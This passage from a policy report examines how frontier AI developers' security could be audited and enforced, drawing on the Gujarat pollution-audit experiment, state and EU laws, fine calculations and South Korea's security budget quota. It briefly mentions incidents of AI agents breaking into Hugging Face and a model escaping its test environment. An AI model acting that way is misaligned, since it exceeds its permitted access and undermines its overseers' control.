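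A security auditor can avoid some of this risk by never handling the weights and using the worthless file to test the same protections. What the auditor learns about a developer's weaknesses is harder to contain. So few people are qualified to do the work that the same auditors may end up knowing the weaknesses of several competing developers.

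## Who audits, who pays and who supervises the auditors

An audit firm that a developer chooses and pays has a reason to please that developer, which can hire another firm if it dislikes a report. To get the job again next year, the firm may agree to a narrower scope or grade a serious finding as minor.

A spending floor raises the fees at stake and leaves the auditor's reason to be lenient in place. Suppose an audit costs the firm $800,000 to carry out and the developer pays $1 million for it. The firm then loses $200,000 a year in profit if the developer goes elsewhere. If a floor requires the developer to find another $15.3 million of qualifying spending, the developer might willingly pay $3 million for the same audit, and a strict auditor would risk losing $2.2 million a year.

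Most research on this conflict has been theoretical. The best experimental evidence comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a two-year study of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution and reported to the factory and the state regulator. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification.

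Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably reporting measurements they hadn't taken.

Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

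- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of a fee from the plant.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, typically ten days later. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

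Towards the end, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For particulates, a harmful air pollutant, the auditors had reported 93 per cent of these plants as within the legal limit, and 73 per cent as in a narrow band just below it. The back-checks found 59 per cent above the limit and 19 per cent in that band. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

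The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 per cent but did not end them. Auditors still put 39 per cent of plants in the band just below the particulate limit, while the back-checks found 14 per cent there. Better recruitment does not explain the improvement, because 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once in the second year and reported more honestly at the plants where the new rules applied.

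The plants' average pollution also fell under the new rules, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. The dirtiest plants made most of the reduction. They had good reason to, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants.

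The experiment tested all four changes as a package, so it cannot show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues have weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own. They also argue that the changes reinforce each other. For instance, back-checks alone would give an audit firm little reason to change while a reputation for leniency still won it customers.

### How far the result carries over to AI developers

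Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. The conflict of interest is the same for AI developers, but the remedy would be harder to copy.

Two honest security teams can search the same network and find different flaws, so repeating a security audit is a weaker check on the auditor than measuring a chimney's emissions again with the same instruments. If each team independently has a 60 per cent chance of finding a particular weakness, there is a 24 per cent chance that the first misses it and the second finds it. A regulator that docked an auditor's pay for every such miss would often punish honest work. But it could fairly repeat the more mechanical parts of an audit, such as comparing access lists.

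A regulator could also test auditors by planting a flaw. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which whoever commissions an inspection secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. With the help of a few people at the developer, the regulator could create an unauthorised account with access to a worthless file stored like the real model weights. An auditor who claimed to have checked every account but did not mention that one would have to explain the omission.

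Random assignment also worked in Gujarat because there were dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants. If only three firms could audit a frontier developer, a new random draw each year would expose the developer's security weaknesses to about two of them, on average, within three years. The regulator could instead choose one firm for several years without a lottery, because what matters is probably that the developer does not choose its own auditor.

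The kind of dishonesty may differ too. Some auditors in Gujarat apparently made up numbers. A well-known security firm would risk far more by doing that, so vague wording and convenient omissions seem more likely, and these are harder to catch with a back-check.

### Five ways to organise audits

| Arrangement | Who chooses the examiner | Who would normally pay | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
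| Independent firm | The developer | The developer | The firm wants to be rehired |
| Licensed verifiers | The developer, from a government list | The developer | The same, unless the government withdraws licences |
| Government examiners | A public agency | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | Hiring and keeping experts |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer, if the arrangement is voluntary | Depends on the agreement | Evaluators may grow close to their hosts |
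| Industry consortium | The developer or the consortium | Its members | Members help write the standard they must meet |

Fathom (2026), a non-profit organisation that promotes licensed verifiers, argues that competing verifiers would keep improving their methods, and that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work "does not hold up in the field". The FRONTIER Act would use this system for the largest developers. But a theft may never be discovered, so the threat of losing a licence gives security verifiers little incentive to do good work unless the government itself checks their work.

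Government examiners don't depend on the companies they inspect for business, and their agencies have access to intelligence about foreign hackers. According to the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and has said that outside audits alone are not enough. But public inspectors may not do better than private auditors. In Gujarat, the court turned to private auditors after losing confidence in the government's inspections.

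Mitch and colleagues compare four forms of governance for AI security. They rate government-enforced security standards highest for protection and compliance, but worst for the burden on industry. Their version would need a new law and a new institute in the Commerce Department. A scheme that authorises developers to sell to the federal government comes in the middle, because it covers only companies that want the business. Industry certification comes below that, because a consortium that set demanding standards might lose members, although developers know which measures are practical. Voluntary cooperation with the government comes last. These ratings are the researchers' judgments, informed by regulation in other industries, and nobody has tried the schemes on AI developers.

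In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An embedded evaluator could see how staff behave day to day, which a visiting auditor has to reconstruct from records and interviews. For example, an evaluator working at OpenAI on 27 June could have asked why the suspicious test run was continuing.

However, Duflo and colleagues cite work by Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Better incentives did change what auditors reported in Gujarat, which is encouraging, but those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant. Under a voluntary promise, the company can also end the arrangement. A law could have a regulator appoint the evaluators, move them between companies every few years and forbid the company to dismiss them.

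### California's two laws

California passed two laws about AI auditors in September 2026, and neither takes the choice of auditor away from the developer.

SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria, according to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Moses's overview gives an earlier date of May 2027. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an organisation, taking into account conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and lapses in the organisation's own cybersecurity.

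A designated organisation may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. This rule prevents one of the problems in Gujarat, where plants could tie an auditor's fee to the contents of the report. It doesn't stop a developer from choosing the most lenient organisation on the list, or an organisation from being lenient in the hope of another contract.

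No developer has to hire one of these organisations. An earlier version of the bill gave developers a strong reason to do so, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. This makes certification less valuable to honest developers, but it also gives developers less reason to look for a lenient auditor.

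AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the same agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The term applies to audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If a developer hires a firm to check whether it reaches SL3, that audit may therefore fall outside the law unless it also serves a state requirement.

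Registered auditors must follow rules on independence:

- They may not have a financial or other interest in the company that would impair their judgment, though a reasonable audit fee does not count as one.
- They may not audit systems or controls that they helped to build.
- They may not assign anyone who worked for the company in the past 12 months on the matter under audit.
- The people doing the audit may not look for a job at the company while they are working on it.

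An earlier version would also have barred auditors from working for the developer for 12 months after the audit. Under the final text, an auditor can join the developer the day after finishing, so the developer could still reward a lenient audit with a job, which the ban was meant to prevent.

The auditor's report must describe any gaps in the auditor's evidence or access, which would help a reader judge how thorough the audit was. But the auditor has to give the report only to the company. In Gujarat, the regulator at least received every report, though it did little with them because it did not trust them.

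Registration is weak evidence of an auditor's quality, because auditors list their credentials and methods and the state must announce that it does not endorse them. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version of the bill as premature because no objective standards existed for judging auditors, according to Citizen Portal. The final law requires auditors to follow recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", so the duty has no effect where there are none. The criteria under SB 813 are due a year before registration becomes compulsory, which partly addresses the Chamber's objection.

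On the whole, the two laws resemble Gujarat's old rules more than its new ones. The old system also had certified auditors, limits on conflicts of interest and the threat of removal, but these did not prevent the false reports.

### Checking the auditors' work

California's agency may investigate complaints of misconduct by a registered auditor, and it can remove the auditor from the register. The law protects the auditor's employees if they report misconduct. But complaints are a poor substitute for back-checks, because often only the auditor and the developer know what the audit left out, and neither has much reason to complain.

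Money for better checks might not be hard to find. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that running an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The same sum would pay for five to ten complete AAL-2 audits at about $1 million each, or for repeating parts of many more.

Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress set up in 2002 to oversee the firms that audit listed American companies. The board decides which firms may do this work, investigates them and imposes fines. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator also wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. If the reasoning from Gujarat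 is right, a similar board for AI would help, but it would help more if it also assigned the auditors.

Some supporters of AI audits rely on auditors' reputations instead. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* points out that a single fraud can destroy an audit firm, as happened to Arthur Andersen after it approved the accounts of the energy company Enron. But the risk to its reputation did not stop Andersen from approving those accounts. Reputation also protects the public only if failures become known, and the theft of model weights may stay secret much longer than a bankruptcy.

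### Whether there are enough auditors

There is no public count of the organisations that could audit a frontier developer's security. Brundage and colleagues found that even the best outside assessments lacked features that are standard in older industries, such as independent auditors who rely heavily on non-public information. In *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's frontier AI law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that the state would need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

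Their contributors' later jobs illustrate the competition for the same few people. One has moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to California's emergency services office.

Audits may also require few people. Suppose, using invented figures, that an audit takes eight people four months, so a team can do three a year. Yearly audits of ten developers would then require four teams, or 32 people. If each developer had a permanent team of eight, the total would be 80. A government could train or employ a few dozen such people if it wanted to.

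Security clearances may be a tighter limit, because much of what governments know about state hackers is classified. Neither California law requires auditors to hold one, and a state could not grant a federal clearance. Mitch and colleagues suggest opening federal vetting and penetration testing programmes to AI developers. It would make sense to extend the vetting to their auditors too.

Auditors are scarce, and they will spend more of their time on license applications if each state licenses its own. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing, according to the Transparency Coalition, and Illinois already requires yearly audits. Under SB 813, California's agency must accept audits prepared for similar requirements where practicable, which should reduce the duplication.

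Amuse on X warns that a shortage of auditors would protect the biggest companies from competition. It imagines a city where only three firms can inspect bridges, appointments take nine months and nobody explains a rejection. A company with billions in revenue can keep an assessor on retainer and wait, but a laboratory with 12 engineers may run out of money during the wait. A $1 million audit would also take up 5 per cent of a $20 million research budget, but only about 0.014 per cent of the illustrative developer's $7 billion.

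The usual reply is that the duties apply only above a certain size, so a new laboratory would not need an auditor. The newsletter Amuse on X concedes that the FRONTIER Act works this way and that it orders a yearly government review of whether there are enough assessors. The reply is convincing for a laboratory of 12 engineers, but less so for a company that has just crossed the threshold and joins the same queue as OpenAI. The newsletter's suggestions would help such a company, including published waiting times and a right to take valid evidence from one assessor to another. But easier switching would also make it easier to shop for a lenient assessor, which is another reason for the regulator to choose the assessor.

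A central pool like the one in Gujarat could spread the cost more fairly. If ten developers spent a combined $50 billion a year on research, a levy of 0.02 per cent would raise $10 million, enough for a $1 million audit of each. The illustrative developer would pay $1.4 million, and one that spent $200 million on research would pay $40,000. Gujarat offers no evidence on whether companies would accept such a levy, because the pool there was funded with money raised for the study.

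## What laws and bills require, and what a breach costs

Legislators have so far regulated AI developers' security practices but let the companies decide how much to spend. Depending on the law, developers must publish a plan for protecting model weights, protect their models adequately, or hire an auditor every year. The leading bill in Congress would add government-licensed verifiers. The fines in the state laws are so small that paying one could cost a developer less than improving its security.

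### Publishing a plan in California and New York

The main duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) apply to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. Each must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it manages catastrophic risks. One of the ten subjects it has to cover is how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer, whether by outsiders or by its own people. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to UC Davis' *How Does Presidential Order on AI Regulation Affect States?*

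SB 53 sets no minimum level of protection. The illustrative developer could write in its framework that staff log in with two proofs of identity and that only people who need the weights for their work can reach them. These measures come from SL1, the lowest level on RAND's scale. If the company applies them, it has published a framework and followed it, even if a criminal gang could easily get past them. The framework must also describe how the company uses industry standards, so a very thin one would look odd next to those of its rivals, but that would not break the law.

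Outsiders may not learn much from the framework, because the developer can black out anything that would endanger its cybersecurity. It must explain what kind of material it removed and keep the original for five years. No independent auditor has to check whether the developer follows the framework. Containing the developer's own agents comes under a separate heading, for models that get around oversight during internal use.

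Under the reporting rule, a developer must tell the state about unauthorised access to its weights within 15 days, but only if the access results in death or bodily injury. Secretly copying a model injures nobody at first, so the state may never hear of the theft, and other developers get no warning. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, lawmakers amended the bill to limit some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, and to cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

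New York also softened its RAISE Act after the governor signed it in December 2025. An amendment she signed in March 2026 replaced a test based on computing power with California's $500 million revenue test. It also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The final law omits the third-party audit in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

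From 1 January 2027, New York requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased model weights (summarised in PRIA's *New York S 8828*). Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. These duties don't apply to companies that only use or host somebody else's model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

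The legislative findings in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeat the statement in California's findings that collective safety depends partly on developers taking due care proportionate to the foreseeable risks. In California, however, a developer that takes too little care breaks the law only if it also departs from its own framework, misleads people, or fails to publish or report something required.

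### Adequate protection in the European Union

Besides documentation, the EU AI Act requires security. Under Article 55, the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. It has no revenue test, so a well-funded laboratory without customers has the same duty as OpenAI. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers for breaches since 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before August 2025.

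A requirement for "adequate" security specifies an outcome but gives no scale for measuring it. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies part of that scale. A developer that signs its safety and security chapter must set a "security goal" that names the attackers its protections should stop. These must include at least insiders and non-state outside attackers, which makes the minimum goal close to the description of SL3. The code also lists measures such as keeping a record of every device and location where the weights are stored, a record an auditor would otherwise have to reconstruct.

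The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. A company that does not sign must still satisfy Article 55, but it can try to show by other means that its protection is adequate. Each signatory sets its own security goal and decides whether to expect an attack by a state. The code does not require a yearly security audit by an independent firm.

The code is much stricter on stolen weights than California's law. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, within five days, whether or not anyone has been hurt. The Commission can also demand information, and in August 2026 it sent requests about security practices. It can compare developers' written answers, but these have the same weakness as the lightest audits, since they depend on what a company reports about itself.

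The Commission may therefore learn more than California's officials do, but the European public may learn less because, as UC Davis points out, the EU law does not require developers to publish their security protocols.

### A yearly audit in Illinois

SB 315, the Illinois audit law, passed the House by 110 to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. It covers the same companies as California's law and requires nearly the same framework. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit requirements don't apply until 1 January 2028, according to the National Law Review.

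Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor determines whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks and reports, describes any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. The audit covers security only because the framework has to cover it.

A developer can get a clean audit report by promising less in its framework. In the earlier audit example, if the framework requires a second signature on every request for access to the weights, and 30 of 600 approvals lack one, the auditor can report a deviation. If the framework doesn't require second signatures, the auditor has no deviation to report, even though the weights are just as exposed.

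Other details also make the Illinois audit weaker than the security audit that RAND's levels would call for:

- The auditor has a right to see "materials". The law does not mention access to systems, so a developer might refuse to let the auditor try to copy a worthless file.
- The audit firm needs experience with specialists in the *safety* of frontier models. A firm that knows how to test model behaviour but has never tested a network could qualify.
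- The developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days. The state can ask to see the report, but the developer may keep the same kinds of redactions, including those that protect its cybersecurity.

The last of these is hard to justify. There are good reasons to hide a list of unfixed weaknesses from the public, but those reasons apply much less to the agency that supervises the law.

To limit conflicts of interest, the law prohibits either the developer or the auditor from having a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, which was the central problem in Gujarat.

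The audits Illinois requires will probably cover security practices that developers also use in other states, because a company is unlikely to run a separate security programme for each state. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) suggests that the three states' requirements could become a de facto national standard. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says the Illinois law is largely modelled on the other two, so a developer could use one framework for all three with few changes.

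### The FRONTIER Act

The proposed FRONTIER Act would create a federal version of these duties. It sorts companies into three tiers, and each company must also meet the duties of the tiers below its own.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report on each new model, reports of serious incidents |
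| Large frontier developer | The same, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over 36 months | A published framework, a yearly audit, registration |
| Very large frontier developer | The same, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over 36 months | Ongoing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

The illustrative developer spends $7 billion a year on research, so it would be in the top tier if it had spent at least $3 billion over the previous two years.

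The yearly audit in the U.S. House of Representatives bill closely follows the one in Illinois, but the auditor would also have access to personnel and systems. The bill would let a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, set minimum requirements for frameworks. The first set would be due within 180 days of the bill becoming law and would have to address the security of non-public weights. If the official required protection against criminal syndicates and insiders, a developer could no longer comply by promising little. This power may matter more for security than the audit, because it would give the auditor a standard that the developer had not written.

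In the top tier, the verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough, as well as whether it keeps its promises. The bill's test is whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning mainly the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. This could be far too easy to pass as a test of security. With no extra security spending, the developer in the example has a 20 per cent chance of a theft that costs other people $4 billion, an expected loss of $800 million. If the model's benefits are worth $10 billion, they easily outweigh that loss and the verifier could approve, even though spending $90 million would cut the expected loss to others to $80 million. A better test would be whether a further precaution is worth its cost, as in Gordon and Loeb's model.

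The verifier would send its report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company would have no chance to ask for changes first. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved proved inadequately protected, unless it could show that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate repair that the company failed to make. That gives verifiers a good reason to report every weakness they find, and perhaps to hide the serious ones in a long list.

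Companies would have to hire a verifier starting one year after the government first licensed one that could take on a client. The bill therefore wouldn't require companies to buy a service before anyone offered it, but a slow start to licensing would also delay the bill's strictest requirement.

The FRONTIER Act would make any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or any loss of control over a model, reportable within 72 hours, even if no one is injured. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the same month that the sponsors introduced the bill. *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Lori Trahan's office, quotes one sponsor, Representative Erin Houchin, citing a model's escape from its developer's test environment. California's definition counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so the Hugging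 Face break-in would probably not have been reportable there as a loss of control.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days and then for 90 days at a time. A company that disobeyed would face fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office.

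### What has happened since the elections

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June 2026. The draft would have required every large developer to hire licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The July bill reserved licensed verification for the top tier. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined package could reach the House floor in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

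The Democrats then won both chambers, and will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup adds that the shape of any AI legislation is still unclear. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill, but the full text had not appeared by the end of the month. If the bill does not pass before the present Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

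The July bill, aimed at the laws in California, New York and Illinois, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reports. The main change in the summary is that the revised version would keep stronger state laws and override weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

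It may be difficult to decide whether the July federal bill or the Illinois law is stronger, and a court could reasonably call either one more protective. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) also raises this problem. The federal auditor would have better access than the Illinois auditor, but a company with $600 million in revenue that had spent $900 million on AI over three years would need an audit only under the Illinois law.

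The new majority makes a federal audit duty more likely, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government leaves any law's scope and timing uncertain. Audits are among the less disputed proposals. Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and third-party auditing. Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress, and Democrats also gained six governorships.

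California's SB 53 lets each company choose its own security standard, which is the law's biggest gap. Governor Newsom's expert panel recommended state security standards on 18 November that could fill this gap if the legislature adopted them. Senator Becker's bill would add a minimum share for safety research.

Other proposals have less to do with protecting weights. The American AI Security Act provides for government review of what models can do. This review could help decide which models need the strongest protection, but it would not establish who can copy them. Anthropic's draft bill and the FRONTIER Act both use revenue and research spending to help decide which companies have duties.

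On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord may make audits more common before Illinois requires them, but a company that abandons it faces no legal penalty.

### The stricter law that California rejected

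California nearly required yearly audits two years before Illinois did. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have made developers of the most expensive models hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. Developers would also have needed to take reasonable precautions against the theft and misuse of a model, including by sophisticated attackers. A draft of the bill on LegiPlex would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology.

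Under the bill, a court could have fined a developer up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 per cent for later ones. The fines would have applied only if the violation caused harm or theft, or imminently threatened public safety, so a developer whose only failing was poor security would often have avoided them.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules up to June 2026, found that the states' most demanding bills had failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice had become law. SB 53 fits that pattern because its framework requirement largely wrote into law what the biggest developers were already doing voluntarily, as the legislature acknowledged in its findings.

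### Comparing the fine with the saving

Suppose a law required developers to spend at least $50 million a year on security and used one of these systems of fines to enforce it. The illustrative developer already spends $34.7 million, so it would save $15.3 million a year by not complying.

The developer would not gain quite that much, because weaker security makes a theft more likely. By the formula in the example, its own expected loss from theft is $44.7 million at its present spending and $33.3 million if it spends $50 million. Its real gain from breaking the law is

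15.3 − (44.7 − 33.3) = $3.9 million

A fine deters a developer if its amount, multiplied by the chance of paying it, is larger than the gain from breaking the rule. The table shows how high that chance would need to be. The first percentage column is for a manager who considers only this year's budget, and the second is for one who also considers the risk of theft.

| Source of the fine | Maximum for this developer | Chance needed to outweigh $15.3 million | Chance needed to outweigh $3.9 million |
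|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York or Illinois, first violation | $1 million | Too small even if certain | Too small even if certain |
| New York or Illinois, later violation | $3 million | Too small even if certain | Too small even if certain |
| SB 1047, first violation, $500 million run | $50 million | 31% | 8% |
| SB 1047, later violation, $500 million run | $150 million | 10% | 3% |
| FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting a year | $365 million | 4% | 1% |
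| EU AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover | $600 million | 3% | Under 1% |

With revenue of $20 billion, the developer takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. If all three states fined it the maximum for the same first violation, it would pay $3 million, which is still less than it would gain. Fines could exceed the gain if a court counted several violations. In Illinois, the maximum fines for two violations would total $4 million, just above the smaller gain, and it would take six violations to exceed $15.3 million.

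None of these laws sets a minimum for security spending, but the same comparison between the fine and the cost of complying applies to the promises in a developer's framework. If a developer promises protections that cost an extra $15.3 million a year and doesn't provide them, California can fine it $1 million per violation. The cheapest legal option is not to promise them. A higher fine would make developers keep their promises more often, but it would also encourage them to promise less unless someone else sets the minimum.

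Illinois' fines make more sense as a way to enforce the audit. A moderately thorough audit costs about $1 million. The fine for skipping the first one can be about the same, and the fine for skipping a later one can be three times as much. But these fines are far too low to make a company repair an expensive weakness that the auditor finds.

The federal and European maximum penalties are large enough to matter even when enforcement is unlikely, though regulators seldom impose the maximum. The FRONTIER Act's total assumes a court counts every day of a full year, and the Commission must consider how serious a breach is and how long it lasts. The EU maximum is 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with little revenue can still face a substantial fine. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which could cost much more than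 the fine.

Besides being fined, a developer could lose customers and investors if a published audit describes a serious failure, and that prospect may worry managers more than a $1 million penalty. The risk depends on how much of the report the company can redact and whether the auditor finds the failure. Larger penalties would make a lenient auditor more valuable to a developer, so legislators who raise them have a stronger reason to stop developers from choosing their own auditors.

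A spending floor has one advantage in enforcement: the shortfall is an amount of money, so the law could set the fine as a multiple of it. A fine of three times the shortfall, for example, would be $45.9 million in this case. For a developer of any size, the expected fine would exceed the saving if the chance of having to pay were above one in three. Under a rule about plans or outcomes, a court would first have to assign a dollar value to a missing second signature or a badly guarded server. But the regulator can calculate the shortfall only from honest accounts, and a developer that had relabeled $15.3 million of its existing costs as security spending would appear to have no shortfall.

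## What happened where spending was fixed by rule

No AI developer has yet been required to spend a minimum amount on security, so evidence about the effects of such rules must come from other industries. The closest precedent is in South Korea, which introduced a quota for security budgets at banks and other financial firms in 2011. Spending minimums for medical care, social responsibility and staff training are less closely related to computer security, but economists have measured the effects of some of them more carefully.

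### South Korea's 5-5-7 rule

In April 2011 a hacker stole customer data from Hyundai Capital, a large lender, and an attack put the systems of Nonghyup, a cooperative bank, out of action for days. That October South Korea's financial regulator set three minimum shares for financial firms, known together as the 5-5-7 rule:

- IT staff had to make up at least 5 per cent of all employees.
- Security staff had to make up at least 5 per cent of IT staff.
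- The security budget had to be at least 7 per cent of the IT budget.

A firm that missed a target had to publish its reasons. The rule was therefore weaker than a true spending floor, since a firm could budget less than 7 per cent if it explained why.

The shares were also less demanding than they sound. A bank with 10,000 employees could comply with 500 IT staff, of whom only 25 worked on security. Because the security minimum was a share of the IT budget, a bank that put off replacing its old computers also lowered the amount it had to set aside for protecting them.

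Serious breaches continued under the rule. *금융권 망분리 현황과 망분리 정책 개선에 대한 고찰* (박, 정 and 이, 2016), a Korean study of network security in finance, lists several. In March 2013, malware disguised as software updates spread to office computers at several firms and deleted data. In January 2014, contractors' employees leaked customer data from three more. As attacks grew, the regulator responded in part by ordering financial firms to separate their networks, a specific protection rather than a larger budget. These breaches don't prove that the quota failed, because it covered the whole industry at once and left no similar group of Korean firms for comparison.

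The quota lapsed at the start of 2020. The regulator, the Financial Services Commission, explained its thinking most clearly later, when it was cutting back detailed security rules in general. In *FSC Proposes Revision to Supervisory Regulation on Electronic Financial Services* (2024), it proposed reducing 293 rules to 166 because the framework had hardly changed since 2006, adapted badly to new threats and encouraged "passive responses" from firms. One provision it wanted to abolish told firms how customers should create passwords. A December 2022 plan, described by Asia Business Daily, would have kept only principles on staff, organisation and budget in the law, and introduced penalties for firms that had no working security system or suffered an incident.

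### A company that would have passed

In August 2025 a hacker broke into Lotte Card, one of South Korea's eight main credit card companies, and stole a large amount of customer information. The company's security budget that year, excluding labour, was 9.7 billion won. That was 9.0 per cent of its IT budget, down from 14.2 per cent in 2020, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lotte Card's Information Security Budget Share Plunged to 9% Last Year*. Bizhankook reports that critics blamed the company's owner, the private equity firm MBK Partners, for putting profit first.

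Lotte Card had cut its share by more than any of its competitors, yet it was still above the old minimum under the 5-5-7 rule. That minimum, seven per cent of its IT budget, would have been about 7.5 billion won, so the company could have cut another 2.1 billion. In its published decision, *제재내용 공개안* (2026), the supervisor penalised the company for not properly setting up and running protections for its online payment system between January 2023 and August 2025, rather than for how much it spent. The supervisor suspended part of the company's business for a month and a half and fined it 5 billion won. Going back to the 2020 share would have cost about 5.7 billion won in 2025 alone, so the fine by itself was smaller than one year's saving.

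The breach shows that a firm can spend well above a respectable percentage on security and still be badly protected, which is the main outcome a legislator would want a minimum percentage to prevent. However, one breach is little evidence of a quota's average effect.

By June 2026 security made up around 6 to 7 per cent of IT budgets across Korean finance, about half the level at big American institutions such as JP Morgan, according to Asia Business Daily. That is close to the old minimum. Perhaps firms had come to treat 7 per cent as normal, or perhaps they had spent so much on new AI projects that security's share fell without anybody cutting security spending. Only figures that use the same definition from before 2011 to after 2020 could settle this.

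### What the regulator did when the attacks got worse

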